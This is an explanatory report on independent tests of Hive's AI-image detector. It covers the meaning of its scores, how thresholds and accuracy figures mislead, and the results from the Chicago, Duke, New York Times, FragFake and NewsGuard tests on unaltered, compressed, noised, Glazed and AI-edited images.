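# Independent Tests of Hive's AI-Image Detector

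## What Hive's detector reports and how tests score it

Hive is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that sells machine-learning models to other businesses, largely for content moderation. Its AI-image detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the picture is more likely to be AI-generated. University researchers and The New York Times have tested the detector since 2023, with accuracy figures ranging from 45% to 100%. The figures vary partly because the testers used different images and counted mistakes differently.

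Hive (2022) introduced the detector in September of that year, when sites such as Getty Images and Newgrounds had begun to ban AI-made art and needed a way to find it without waiting for users to report it. The detector is a classifier, a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples with known answers. Hive trained it on millions of AI-generated and human-made images. The human-made images included photographs, drawings, paintings and memes from across the web. Most other details are proprietary, though NVIDIA's *hive / ai-generated-image-detection*, a short technical description of version 1.0, identifies the model as an EfficientNet-B4, a standard type of neural network for images. It lists the methods of collecting and labelling the training data as "unknown", so outside testers cannot check whether Hive trained its model on their test images, or on images much like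 them.

Anyone can try the detector through a free web page or browser extension. Businesses pay for an API, which lets their own software submit images automatically. The entry-level API in Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* has a default limit of 100 requests a day. For *AI-generated Image Detection*, a comparison of detectors, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) at Duke University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked Hive about API access and prices but received no reply. They uploaded images to the free page by hand instead. Because that page allowed only 100 images a day, they kept their sample to 200, although their full test sets held 2,000 each.

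### Two models, two scores

Hive's product documentation, *Image and Video Detection*, describes a service that runs two models on each image. One scores whether the image is "entirely AI-generated". It returns values for "AI-generated" and "not AI-generated", which sum to 1, and a guess at the source from a list of more than ninety generators. The other model detects deepfakes, by which Hive means images in which AI has mapped one person's face onto another's. It finds and scores every face in the image and returns the highest score.

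A real photograph with a swapped face can thus correctly receive a low AI-generated score and a high deepfake score. If a tester includes face swaps among the fakes but reads only the AI-generated score, the tester may count as misses some images that the deepfake score would have identified. AI-edited images, in which AI has changed only part of a real picture, are harder to classify. They are not "entirely" AI-generated, yet Hive's list of sources includes inpainting tools, which redraw a selected part of an image.

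Hive calls its numbers confidence scores. Readers can treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that an image is AI-generated only if someone has confirmed this on a large set of images with known origins, and only for a similar mix of real and AI-generated images.

### Classifiers and watermark detectors

Guo and colleagues call Hive's model a passive detector because it relies on traces that generators leave in an image by accident. A watermark detector instead tries to read a faint signal, invisible to people, that the company running the generator added to the image. For StegaStamp, one of the watermarks the researchers tested, the detector extracts 32 bits from an image and compares them with the original 32-bit string. Because the odds of a chance match are easy to calculate, the researchers could choose in advance a cut-off that would mistake an unmarked image for a marked one less than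 once in 10,000 times. No comparable calculation exists for a classifier like Hive's, so testers have to measure its errors on actual photographs.

The main weakness of watermarks is their limited coverage. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok and found that each recognises only content from its own company's tools. Heavy compression or cropping can also destroy the signal. Watermark detectors cannot identify images that predate the watermark, or images from a freely available generator whose user left out the watermark. Guo and colleagues recommend watermark detection where both watermark and passive detectors apply, and passive detectors for these remaining cases.

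If an image file contains C2PA metadata, a record of the image's origin, Hive's service also returns it. Hive advises customers not to rely on this record alone, since people can remove or falsify it.

### From a score to a verdict

To turn a score into a verdict, someone must choose a threshold and treat every image that scores above it as AI-generated. Hive recommends a threshold of 0.9 for both AI-generated and deepfake images, and advises customers to adjust it to their needs. Testers often use 0.5 instead. For example, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) applied 0.5 to all 36 detectors it compared, including Hive's.

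Raising the threshold cannot increase the number of fake or real images that Hive flags. At a threshold of 0.5, Hive therefore catches at least as many fakes as it would at 0.9, and wrongly flags at least as many real images.

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a test set contains 100 images, 80 fake and 20 real, and an imaginary Detector A flags 60 of the fakes and 1 of the real images.

- Its **detection rate**, the share of fakes that it flags, is 60/80, or 75%. Papers also call this recall or sensitivity.
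- Its **miss rate**, the share of fakes that it passes as real, is 20/80, or 25%. Papers also call this the false negative rate.
- Its **false alarm rate**, the share of real images that it flags, is 1/20, or 5%. Papers also call this the false positive rate, and some report its complement, specificity, which here is 95%.
- Its **accuracy**, the share of all images that it classifies correctly, is (60 + 19)/100, or 79%.

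A rule that calls every image fake would have higher accuracy. It would be right about all 80 fakes and wrong about all 20 real images, scoring 80% without telling any two images apart. This always-fake baseline equals the share of fakes in the test set, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing that share. The test set that Deshmukh and colleagues built has 79 fakes and 21 real images, so its baseline is 79%. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose AI model in their comparison, flagged all 21 real images as fake and still reached 71% accuracy.

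Accuracy also depends on the share of fake images in the test set. With the same miss and false alarm rates, Detector A would score 85% on a set that was half fake and 91% on a set with 20 fake and 80 real images. Two studies can therefore report different accuracies for a detector that had the same error rates in both.

### Good ranking, poor verdicts

AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every fake scores above every real image. The always-fake rule gives all images the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

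A high AUC does not guarantee good verdicts. Suppose that Detector B gives the same 100 images these scores:

| Score | Fake images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0 |

There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a fake image with a real one. The fake scores higher in 72 × 20 = 1,440 of those pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. But only 24 fakes score above 0.5, so at that threshold Detector B catches 30% of the fakes and its accuracy is 44%, far below the always-fake baseline. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would not change the scores or the AUC, but Detector B would then catch 90% of the fakes, still without a false alarm, and its accuracy would be 92%.

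Hive's result in VendorBench-100 closely resembles this example. Its AUC was 0.900, and its detection rate at the 0.5 threshold was 30.4%. Its scores mostly ranked fakes above real images, but most of the fakes scored too low to count as AI-generated. A lower threshold would have helped on those images, but a user has to choose a threshold before knowing which images are fake, and a value that suits one collection may cause many false alarms on another.

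### How far to trust a "real" verdict

People who use a detector usually have a different question from the one that the miss rate answers. They have an image that the detector has passed as real, and they want to know the chance that it is fake anyway. That chance depends on the miss rate *m*, the false alarm rate *f* and the share *p* of fakes among the images that they check:

chance that a passed image is fake = *mp* / [*mp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)]

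The numerator is the share of all images that are fake and pass as real. The denominator is that share plus the share that are real and pass correctly. In the invented test, Detector A passes 20 fakes and 19 real images, so the chance that a passed image is fake is 20/39, or 51%. Its "real" verdict is wrong about half the time, even though it catches three-quarters of the fakes and rarely flags a real image.

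If only 5% of the images were fake, about 56% of the images that the same detector flagged would be real, and only 1.4% of those it passed would be fake. A website that screens every upload may be close to this situation, while a fact-checker who examines only suspicious pictures may be closer to the first. Neither can tell how reliable a verdict is from a published accuracy figure alone.

### Perfect scores on small samples

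Hive made no errors when Guo and colleagues tested it on 100 AI-generated and 100 real images, all unaltered. This is a good result, but it does not show that the detector's true error rate is zero. If that rate is *e*, the chance of no errors on *n* independently chosen images is (1 − *e*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so zero errors in *n* trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*.

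Based on the Duke test, Hive's miss rate and false alarm rate could each be as high as about 3%. At a 3% false alarm rate, a website that checked a million real photographs a day would wrongly flag 30,000 of them. Hive also raised no false alarms in VendorBench-100, but that test included only 21 real images, so the false alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

The rule accounts only for chance in which images were selected, and it assumes that future images will resemble the tested ones. All 100 AI-generated images in the Duke sample came from one generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Guo and colleagues add that Hive's detector may have been trained on similar examples, which would make the test easier.

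### Which tests count, and for how long

In this report, an independent test is one done by researchers or journalists with no stake in the product. This excludes vendors' own measurements, comparisons by rival vendors, and reviews on websites that earn a commission when readers sign up. Deshmukh and colleagues note that outsiders rarely verify the accuracy figures that vendors advertise. A study is still independent if a vendor uses it in marketing, as Hive does with a 2024 University of Chicago study by Anna Yoo Jeong Ha, Josephine Passananti and colleagues, but a company's summary can't replace the study as evidence.

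Each result is also tied to the date of the test. Hive's product page, *AI-Generated & Deepfake Content Detection*, promises regular updates to cover new generators. Hive's *Clear Winner* (2024), a September blog post, reports that the company had added at least 12 "model architectures" since the Chicago study came out in February. Hive's *Terms of Use* (2025) reserve the right to change the service "with or without notice", so testers cannot count on being told about an update. An old result may understate what the current model can do, or overstate it if newer generators have become harder to detect.

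Repeating an old test on the same images does not fully solve this problem, because the terms also allow Hive to use images from its free demo to develop and improve its services. A later version could score better partly because Hive had trained it on the test images.

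## A controlled comparison with other detectors and human judges

*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti et al., 2024) compared Hive with four other automated detectors and almost 4,000 people on one collection of human art and AI-generated images. Hive classified 98.03% of the unaltered images correctly, more than any other single detector or any group of people. This is still the highest accuracy among the larger tests of Hive, but the test dates from early 2024 and covers only art.

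### Matching human art with AI images

The researchers, most of them at the University of Chicago, collected 280 works from 53 artists, 40 in each of seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil and acrylic, photography, sketch, and watercolor. They cropped out signatures and made the images square. Most generators produce square, unsigned pictures, so the shape or a signature could otherwise have identified the human works.

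To make the AI images, the researchers picked ten human works at random in each style and ran them through BLIP, a program that writes captions for images. They used the captions, with small corrections, as prompts for five generators: DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and style-specific versions of SDXL from the website CIVITAI. This gave 350 images with roughly the same subjects and styles as the human works, so a detector would have gained little from having learned, for example, that AI users often ask for dragons.

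Three of the five detectors were commercial services: Hive, Optic (which runs the website AI or Not) and Illuminarty. The other two, DIRE and DE-FAKE, came from academic research. DIRE passes an image through a diffusion model, the kind behind most current image generators, and measures how much the image changes. DE-FAKE is a classifier that the Chicago team trained using a published method.

The human judges formed three groups. The first was 177 crowdworkers, almost none of them artists, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The second was 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media. The third was 13 experts, well-known professional artists who the team knew had experience spotting AI images. Each person saw 20 random images and rated each one on a five-point scale, from "human art (very confident)" to "AI-generated (very confident)". The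 researchers discarded ratings of images the person had seen before.

To put detectors on the same scale, the researchers divided the scores from 0% to 100% into five equal bands. They counted a score below 40% as a verdict of human art and a score above 60% as a verdict of AI-generated art. They left out scores between 40% and 60%, as they did "not sure" answers from people.

### Results on unaltered images

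| Detector or group | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 98.03% | 3.17% | 0% |
| Optic | 90.67% | 1.15% | 24.47% |
| Expert artists | 83.00% | 14.63% | 20.78% |
| Professional artists | 75.32% | 25.37% | 23.53% |
| Illuminarty | 72.65% | 4.69% | 67.40% |
| Crowdworkers | 59.23% | 40.75% | 40.81% |
| DIRE (most accurate of six versions) | 55.40% | 0.86% | 99.29% |
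| DE-FAKE | 50.32% | 56.00% | 41.79% |

Hive outperformed the other commercial services because it wrongly flagged less human art as AI-generated. Optic missed fewer AI images than Hive did, but it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human works, and Illuminarty flagged two-thirds of them.

The DIRE version in the table flagged almost every image as fake. Its 55.40% accuracy is almost the same as the 55.56% it would have scored by calling every image fake, because 350 of the 630 images were fake. Another version of DIRE missed 67% of the AI images.

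The researchers also combined the three commercial detectors by taking whichever score was furthest from 50%. This raised accuracy slightly, to 98.75%. The combination missed 6 AI images, compared with 11 for Hive alone, but added one false alarm.

### How many human works Hive judged

Ha and colleagues describe a test on all 280 human works, but Hive's published results are consistent with only 210. Of the 350 AI images, Hive gave uncertain scores to 3 and missed 11, so it correctly identified 336 of the 347 it classified. Adding 210 correctly classified human works gives 546 out of 557, or 98.03%, which is the published accuracy. With 280 human works, the accuracy would have been 616 out of 627, or 98.25%.

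The figures for Optic and Illuminarty also fit 210 human works, while those for DIRE and DE-FAKE fit 280. The difference is probably because the researchers set 70 works aside for a separate test of upscaling, in which an AI tool increases an image's resolution. They list 210 ordinary human artworks and 70 upscaled ones in their description of the human survey.

The scoring rule excluded only 3 of Hive's 560 images, but 24 of Optic's and about 59 of Illuminarty's. If every excluded image counted as an error, accuracy would fall to 97.5% for Hive, 86.8% for Optic and 65.0% for Illuminarty, which would widen Hive's lead.

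Hive made no errors on the smaller sample of 210 human works, but by the 3/*n* rule, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. Suppose an art contest receives one AI-generated entry for every 19 human ones. At that false alarm rate and Hive's measured miss rate, about 22% of the entries Hive flagged would be human work. The contest would still need to check each flagged entry, perhaps by asking the artist for sketches or a recording of the work in progress.

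The false-positive rate for art in general could be higher than 1.4%, because the 210 works were not an independent random sample. Most artists sent eight pieces each, and pieces by the same artist tend to be similar. The researchers also recruited the artists through Cara, a portfolio site that uses filters to keep AI images out. If the submitted works had already passed those filters, the sample may contain too few of the human works that detectors tend to mistake for AI.

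The researchers ran all the human art through a paid Hive account because Hive's terms allowed it to train on images from its free web page but not on those from its paid service. This kept the test from adding the art to Hive's training data, though Hive may already have collected some of the same works from the web.

### Differences between generators

Each generator supplied 70 images. Hive flagged all the images from SDXL and CIVITAI, 98.57% from DALL-E 3, 94.29% from Midjourney and 91.04% from Firefly. All three images with uncertain scores came from Firefly, and its figure excludes them. With them included, Hive flagged 61 of the 70 Firefly images, or 87%. Art style made no notable difference to the automated detectors.

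Ha and colleagues suggest that Hive did worst on Firefly because Firefly was the newest of the major generators, so Hive would have had fewer of its images to train on. They could not check this because Hive does not publish its training data. Hive also missed only six Firefly images and four Midjourney images, and a difference that small does not show that Firefly images were harder to detect.

The evidence is better for the general idea that a classifier needs training images similar to the ones it will judge. The researchers trained DE-FAKE on images that SDXL made from captions of everyday photographs. It was 92.44% accurate on images of that kind, but only 50.3% accurate on images that the same generator made from the art captions. Hive, however, reliably detected images from CIVITAI's versions of SDXL, so adapting a familiar generator to a particular art style did not hide its output.

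Professional artists recognised 75.40% of Firefly's images as AI-generated, compared with 61.53% of Midjourney's, which also suggests that Firefly's images were not simply the most convincing. They seem to have been particularly difficult for Hive, and a lack of training examples is a plausible cause.

### Why experts flagged human art

The 13 experts were the best human judges, but they wrongly flagged about one in five human works as AI-generated. Many were frustrated when they saw their results, because they had noticed real flaws but mistaken the artists' errors for signs of AI. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of line with the latch itself. The experts thought an AI generator had caused the inconsistency, and later attributed it to the artist's inattention.

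The same close inspection helped the experts identify AI images. The researchers showed them six AI images that had fooled the most professional artists and asked how they could tell the images were AI-made. In a watercolor, the experts pointed to white marks on top of dark feathers. Watercolor is transparent, so a painter cannot put white over a dark area like that. In a pencil sketch, they found lines that neither pencil nor charcoal could have made.

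Experts check whether a person could have made the picture with the materials it appears to show, while a classifier like Hive's relies on statistical patterns from its training images. Unskilled human work can look wrong to an expert even when Hive classifies it correctly. The researchers expected the experts' methods to keep working as generators improve, because this kind of physical knowledge is hard to learn from images alone, but their study did not test this prediction.

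The expert figures rest on only 200 judgements and correspond to 16 false alarms on 77 human works and 18 misses on 123 AI images. With a sample of that size, the experts' true accuracy could be between about 77% and 88%, and the range is wider because only 13 people took part. Even 88% is well below Hive's accuracy.

The crowdworkers' accuracy was 59.23%, lower than the 62.5% or so they would have scored by calling every image fake, since the test had 350 AI images and 210 human-made ones. They could tell the two kinds apart slightly, calling 59% of the AI images fake and 41% of the human-made ones. The professional artists did much better, but they had volunteered for a study about AI art and may have known more about it than most artists do.

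### Applying the result outside art

The researchers included photographs as an art form and did not test pictures of news events. At most 40 of the human works were photographs, and even with no errors on 40 images, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7.5%. News photographs have also usually been compressed and resized several times before they reach a fact-checker, whereas the artists sent their own digital files directly to the researchers.

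The AI images were also easier to detect, in one respect, than those a fraudster might submit. The researchers used the generators' output from fixed prompts, while someone trying to sell AI art as their own can make dozens of versions and keep the most convincing one.

At the time of the main test, Hive's model could name nine generators as the possible source of an image. It could name 27 by April 2024 and can name more than ninety now. The 98.03% result therefore applies to an early version of the model, tested on the generators of that time.

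In its "Clear Winner" post, Hive repeats the study's main figures correctly. The phrase "clear winner" comes from the paper, where it describes Hive's performance against the other automated detectors on unaltered images. Hive goes further by calling its model "unparalleled" among both detectors and people, and it leaves out Optic's lower miss rate and its own model's weaker result on Firefly.

The post and the paper differ most over Glaze, which at its high setting made Hive miss about a third of the AI images. Hive argues that few people apply Glaze to AI images, so the result has "little bearing" on the model's overall quality. That argument is reasonable for a website that screens ordinary uploads, but much less so for a contest or a publisher, whose main concern is people trying to avoid detection. Ha and colleagues treated such evasion as a lasting weakness and recommended that organisations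 use human experts alongside automated tools in critical cases.

### People and newer generators

People without training have probably become worse at spotting AI-generated images since the Chicago study. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognise images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. The closest equivalent in the Chicago study is the crowdworkers' detection rate of 59%.

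In an online quiz by Microsoft researchers, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*). Averages like these can hide weaker results on particular generators. The Chicago crowdworkers recognised 68% of SDXL's images but only half of Midjourney's. An interest in art may not help much. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), 33 high school art students judged six AI-generated and six human works and identified exactly half of the AI ones.

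Hive's lead over people may not have grown even if human accuracy has fallen, because newer generators may be harder for classifiers too. The University of Florida (2026) reported from a study with thousands of participants that detection algorithms may now outperform people on still images of faces. This is some evidence for using a detector on such images, but it includes no accuracy figure for Hive.

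Iufereva and Mozelius's *Deepfake Detection*, a smaller comparison, tested Hive and four other free detectors on four AI-generated images of the Israel–Hamas war, counting a score of at least 80% as a success. Hive identified three of the four and missed a picture of a father with his children in the rubble of Gaza. WasItAI, another free tool, identified all four.

The two researchers served as the human judges and already knew the images were fake, so they could describe visible flaws, such as a six-fingered hand, but could not measure how often people are fooled. They also used no real photographs, so a tool that flagged every image would have scored perfectly. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, which is far too wide to rank Hive against WasItAI or to say whether Hive does better on war images than on art.

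## Newspaper and laboratory tests on altered images

Hive's 98.03% accuracy in the Chicago study applies to unaltered images. Websites often compress and shrink pictures, people apply filters, and some users alter AI images to avoid detection. In tests since 2023, such changes have mostly made Hive miss fakes and rarely made it flag real images. It missed about 8% of AI images after heavy compression and a third after they were treated with Glaze, a tool that protects artwork from AI imitation. It missed 45% of images that AI had only partly changed.

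### The New York Times tests

In June 2023, Stuart A. Thompson and Tiffany Hsu of The New York Times tested Hive and four other detectors on more than 100 AI-generated images and real photographs. *How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?*, an excerpt on the research blog beSpacific, gives the size of the test, and the NZ Herald reprinted the findings.

One test image was a convincing black-and-white portrait that an artist had made with Midjourney. Most of the detectors identified it as fake. The reporters then added a little grain, nearly invisible to the naked eye, and Hive was among the detectors that now classified it as a real photograph.

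Hive also failed on an image that another artist made with Midjourney. The artist had asked for a vintage photograph of a giant Neanderthal among ordinary men, and Midjourney produced a towering, yeti-like creature beside a couple. All five detectors got it wrong despite the absurdity of the scene, because they look for patterns in the pixels and ignore context. Hive correctly identified a higher-resolution copy as AI-generated.

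Kevin Guo, Hive's co-founder and chief executive, told the reporters that detectors tend to do poorly on altered or low-quality images. The pixels of an AI image contain clues to its origin, and resizing or distorting the image changes those pixels, so the "additional digital signal is going away". Guo has an interest in blaming the image, but the two copies of the giant support his explanation. They showed the same scene, so the difference in quality probably caused the different results.

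These examples show that small changes can reverse a verdict, but not how often they do. The reprinted article gives no overall error rate for Hive.

Three years later, the New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes* (2026) described a larger test, with more than 1,000 scans of images, video and audio by over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools recognised a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated. They did worse on an image of an invented seaside port with few visible signs of AI, possibly because some companies train their detectors mainly on faces. Overall, the tools judged real images more accurately than fakes.

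The syndicated text of the 2026 article does not mention Hive, so its findings are about detectors in general. Laboratory tests are the best sources for Hive's own error rates.

### Compression, noise and Glaze

Ha and colleagues altered the 350 AI images from their main test in four ways and ran them through the three commercial detectors again.

- **JPEG compression** makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail. The researchers used a quality setting of 15 out of 100, much lower than websites normally use.
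- **Gaussian noise** changes the brightness of each pixel by a random amount. The researchers kept the standard deviation, a measure of the typical change, to 0.025. If black is 0 and white is 1, that is about 6 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.
- **An adversarial perturbation** is a small change calculated to mislead a particular AI model. The target here was CLIP, a public image model on which some detectors rely.
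- **Glaze**, a University of Chicago tool, adds faint changes to artwork so that AI models cannot easily copy its style. Three members of the research team had helped to create it. Artists had discussed online whether Glaze made detectors flag human art or pass AI images as human.

The table shows each detector's detection rate, leaving out images with uncertain scores.

| Alteration | Hive | Optic | Illuminarty |
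|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.83% | 98.85% | 95.31% |
| JPEG compression | 91.88% | 97.98% | 93.19% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.73% | 52.63% | 61.43% |
| Perturbation aimed at CLIP | 93.00% | 80.42% | 94.34% |
| Glaze, medium | 69.73% | 62.62% | 89.80% |
| Glaze, high | 67.56% | 58.00% | 89.22% |

Optic caught the most AI images when they were unaltered, but adding mild noise made it miss almost half of them, so a ranking based on unaltered images may not hold for altered ones. Hive was much better than its rivals at detecting AI images with added noise. Its detection rate was about three percentage points lower with noise than with compression, or roughly 11 images out of 350, which is only weak evidence that noise is harder for Hive than compression.

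Glaze reduced Hive's detection rate far more. At the high setting, Hive's published rates are consistent with 109 misses among 336 images, with uncertain scores for the other 14. If those 14 count as failures, Hive caught 227 of the 350 images, or 65%. Illuminarty appears to have caught more, but it also falsely flagged 57% of human works with Glaze as AI-generated.

Hive flagged only 3.23% of the human art altered with strong Glaze, about 9 of 279 works. It flagged none of the unaltered human art, so artists who protect their work with Glaze may face a slightly higher risk of a false accusation. The researchers applied the other alterations only to AI images, so they did not measure how often Hive flags compressed or noisy human art.

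Some AI images were much easier to detect after alteration than others. Hive's score stayed at 99% or higher under every alteration for 129 of the 350 AI images, including 26 of the 50 cartoon-style images but only 6 of the 50 photographic ones. Hive may still have classified many of the other photographic images correctly with lower scores, but the difference suggests that the averages for art may not apply to photographs.

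Only 6 of Midjourney's 70 images kept such high scores, compared with 31 of Firefly's, although Firefly's unaltered images had been the hardest for Hive to detect. One generator's images can therefore be easier to detect than another's when unaltered, but more likely to lose their high scores when altered.

In a follow-up test with another kind of alteration, Hive was more accurate and robust in June 2024 than in April, so its results in the table may understate how well later versions perform.

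### Pairing Hive with an expert

The 13 expert artists in the Chicago study all used Glaze on their own published work, which may have helped them tell AI images from human art even after Glaze was applied. To test this, the researchers applied medium-strength Glaze to 100 AI images and 100 human works and showed each expert 20 of the 200.

The experts missed 8.97% of the AI images, compared with 20.62% for Hive. But they also flagged 23.53% of the human works, compared with Hive's 4.04%, so Hive was still more accurate, at 87.76% to 83.44%. Glaze had almost no effect on the experts' accuracy, which had been 83.00% on unaltered images.

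Experts missed AI images in 7 of 78 judgements and Hive in 20 of 97 verdicts, samples small enough that the size of the experts' advantage is uncertain. Hive had missed 30% of the full set of AI images at the same Glaze setting, so the smaller sample may have been unusually easy for it, or the detector may have changed between the tests.

Ha and colleagues then combined Hive with one expert per image. If the two disagreed, the more confident verdict won.

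| Images | Judge | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Hive | 98.03% | 3.17% | 0% |
| Unaltered | Expert | 83.00% | 14.63% | 20.78% |
| Unaltered | Hive and expert | 92.19% | 7.63% | 8.11% |
| With Glaze | Hive | 87.12% | 19.70% | 6.06% |
| With Glaze | Expert | 84.85% | 7.46% | 23.08% |
| With Glaze | Hive and expert | 92.54% | 8.82% | 6.06% |

On images altered with Glaze, Hive and the expert together missed only slightly more fakes than the expert alone and raised no more false alarms than Hive alone. On unaltered images, adding the expert made the results worse than Hive's alone, because a confident but mistaken expert could overrule a correct score.

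A contest or publisher usually does not know which images have Glaze. By these figures, adding an expert to every decision would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 52% of the images had it. The case for an expert is therefore stronger when someone already suspects an attempt to avoid detection than for routine screening. The comparison is rough, because the pair judged only about 130 images with Glaze and 190 without.

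### Stronger noise in the Duke test

Guo and colleagues tested Hive with noise eight times as strong as in the Chicago study. They reused the 100 real and 100 AI images that Hive had classified without error, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 51 brightness steps instead of 6. The real images were everyday photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection whose captions had also served as prompts for the AI images.

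Hive missed 23 of the 100 noisy AI images but still flagged none of the real photographs, for an accuracy of 88.5%. With a sample of this size, its true miss rate could be between about 15% and 32%.

The miss rate was about twice Hive's 11% in the Chicago noise test. One team used art from five generators and the other used photographic scenes from one, so the comparison does not show that eight times as much noise doubles the misses. The Duke sample was also easier for Hive before anyone added noise.

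Illuminarty's miss rate rose from 20% to 86% in the Duke test, while its false alarm rate fell from 20% to zero. Noise apparently pushed its scores towards "real" for all kinds of images. Something similar may have happened to Hive, in which case a lower threshold would have caught some of the fakes it missed. The published results include only final verdicts, which are not enough to tell whether this happened.

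Two watermark detectors, StegaStamp and Smoothed StegaStamp, made no errors with or without noise. The researchers had included noisy images in StegaStamp's training. The smoothed version also adds random noise to 100 copies of an image and uses the median result, so moderate extra noise has little effect on it.

Other watermarks were less robust. In a separate part of the study, JPEG compression at quality 20 reduced the accuracy of Meta's Stable Signature watermark to 72%.

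The paper appears in the proceedings of a June 2026 computer-vision workshop, CVF's *Synthetic & Adversarial ForEnsics*, but Guo and colleagues had already reported the Hive results in 2024. The figures therefore describe a much older version of the detector than the publication date suggests.

### AI-edited images

Compression, noise and Glaze alter the whole picture, while edits may affect only part of it. When only part is edited, the detector's result depends on how much of the picture originally came from AI.

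The Chicago researchers collected 40 AI images that people had partly painted over by hand. The commercial detectors and human judges often labelled these AI-generated, much as they did ordinary AI images. The researchers also enlarged 70 human works with Magnific AI, an AI upscaling tool. The detectors and judges rated these much like ordinary human art, even though AI had processed the entire image. The researchers published these results as charts of score distributions, without separate error rates for Hive.

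Hive does much worse on real photographs in which AI has changed a detail. In *FragFake*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that it identified only 55 of 100 partly edited images as AI-generated. They attribute the misses to the large amount of authentic content in such images, which leads a classifier to treat the whole picture as real.

Hive has rarely flagged real images in other tests, whereas a coin flip would flag half of them. A flag from Hive can therefore be useful evidence of an edit, even with a detection rate of 55%, but a pass is much weaker evidence that an image is unedited. If half of the photographs that a fact-checker examined were partly edited, and Hive flagged 55% of those and none of the untouched ones, about 31% of the photographs that it passed would still be edited.

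Sun and colleagues used this result to argue for a different kind of detector. They trained general AI models that process images and text on photographs in which an editing tool had added or replaced an object. The best of these models averaged more than 98% accuracy at telling edited photographs from originals, so local edits do leave traces that a detector can learn to recognise. However, the test edits came from the same four tools as the training edits, and models trained on some tools' edits did less well on edits from others.

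NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested AI-image detectors on edited news photographs. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war and had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok make two edited versions of each. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blurred background. The heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to sink. They ran all 45 images through Hive and four other detectors, using a 50% threshold.

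Hive flagged none of the 15 original images, but with so few images, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Its result on the heavy edits is unclear because Blachez and colleagues say that it flagged nine of them but give a detection rate of 73.33%, which would be 11 out of 15. Either way, three of the other tools did better, catching between 12 and 15, and only Sightengine did worse, with five.

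These rates are higher than the 55% that Sun and colleagues found, but the samples are too small and the edits too different for a close comparison. A chatbot may also redraw much of a picture when someone asks it to change one part, which would give a detector more AI-generated content to find.

Hive flagged 27% of the lightly edited images, while ScamAI, another of the detectors, flagged 93%. The companies disagree on whether a real photograph with AI-adjusted lighting should count as AI-generated, so neither figure is simply an error rate. Flags on lightly edited material can still mislead people. During the war, social media users cited a 96.9% score from Hive to dismiss an authentic video of Israel's prime minister that had apparently gone through a filter or light edit.

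Other detectors have the same difficulty with edits. In the 2023 Times test, most of the services had trouble with a photograph that reporters had extended beyond its borders with Adobe's AI tool. In 2026, The New York Times found that most detectors missed AI edits, including one in a picture the White House posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

### Why compression did less harm

According to *GlobalForge* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), detectors generally rely on small patterns that generators leave among neighbouring pixels, and compression and blur easily destroy these patterns. Yet Hive still caught 92% of the AI images after JPEG compression at quality 15, which by this account should have greatly reduced its detection rate.

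Hive's undisclosed training data probably help explain why its detector handles compression better than strong noise. Hive collected many of its training images from the web, where JPEG files are common, so the detector has probably learned to recognise AI images despite compression. The Duke researchers found that training on altered images made their own detectors more robust to alterations. Ha and colleagues suggest that Hive coped with mild noise because its training images already contained some. Noise as strong as Duke's is much less common online, and it can hide traces of AI generation that survive compression.

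Training data may also explain why Glaze was so effective. Many artists put Glaze on their own work, but few people use it on AI images. A classifier trained on images from the web could therefore learn to treat Glaze as a sign of human work. This fits the Chicago results, in which strong Glaze raised Hive's miss rate by 29 percentage points but its false alarm rate by only 3. The perturbation designed to mislead CLIP, another AI model, had little effect on Hive, so an attack on one model does not necessarily work on another.

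Compression weakens traces that were present across the whole image, whereas most of a partly edited photograph never contained any. A detector would need to learn from partly edited photographs, since training on compressed images would not solve this problem. It would also need to give weight to a small suspicious area even when the rest of the picture is real.

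## Tests on political fakes and deliberately hard images

Two later tests used images closer to those that fact-checkers and fraud investigators see, and Hive missed more fakes in both than it had on unaltered art. It missed 18.5% of political fakes from social media in September 2025, and 70% of those in a July 2026 benchmark of deliberately difficult images. Across both, it wrongly flagged only one of 53 real images.

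### Political images from social media

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), all at Purdue University, tested detectors on 232 images they selected from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which contains manipulated political media and authentic media that people had called fake. The images were posted between 2018 and September 2025, mostly on X. About 87% were at 480p or 720p resolution, probably because social media sites shrink uploads.

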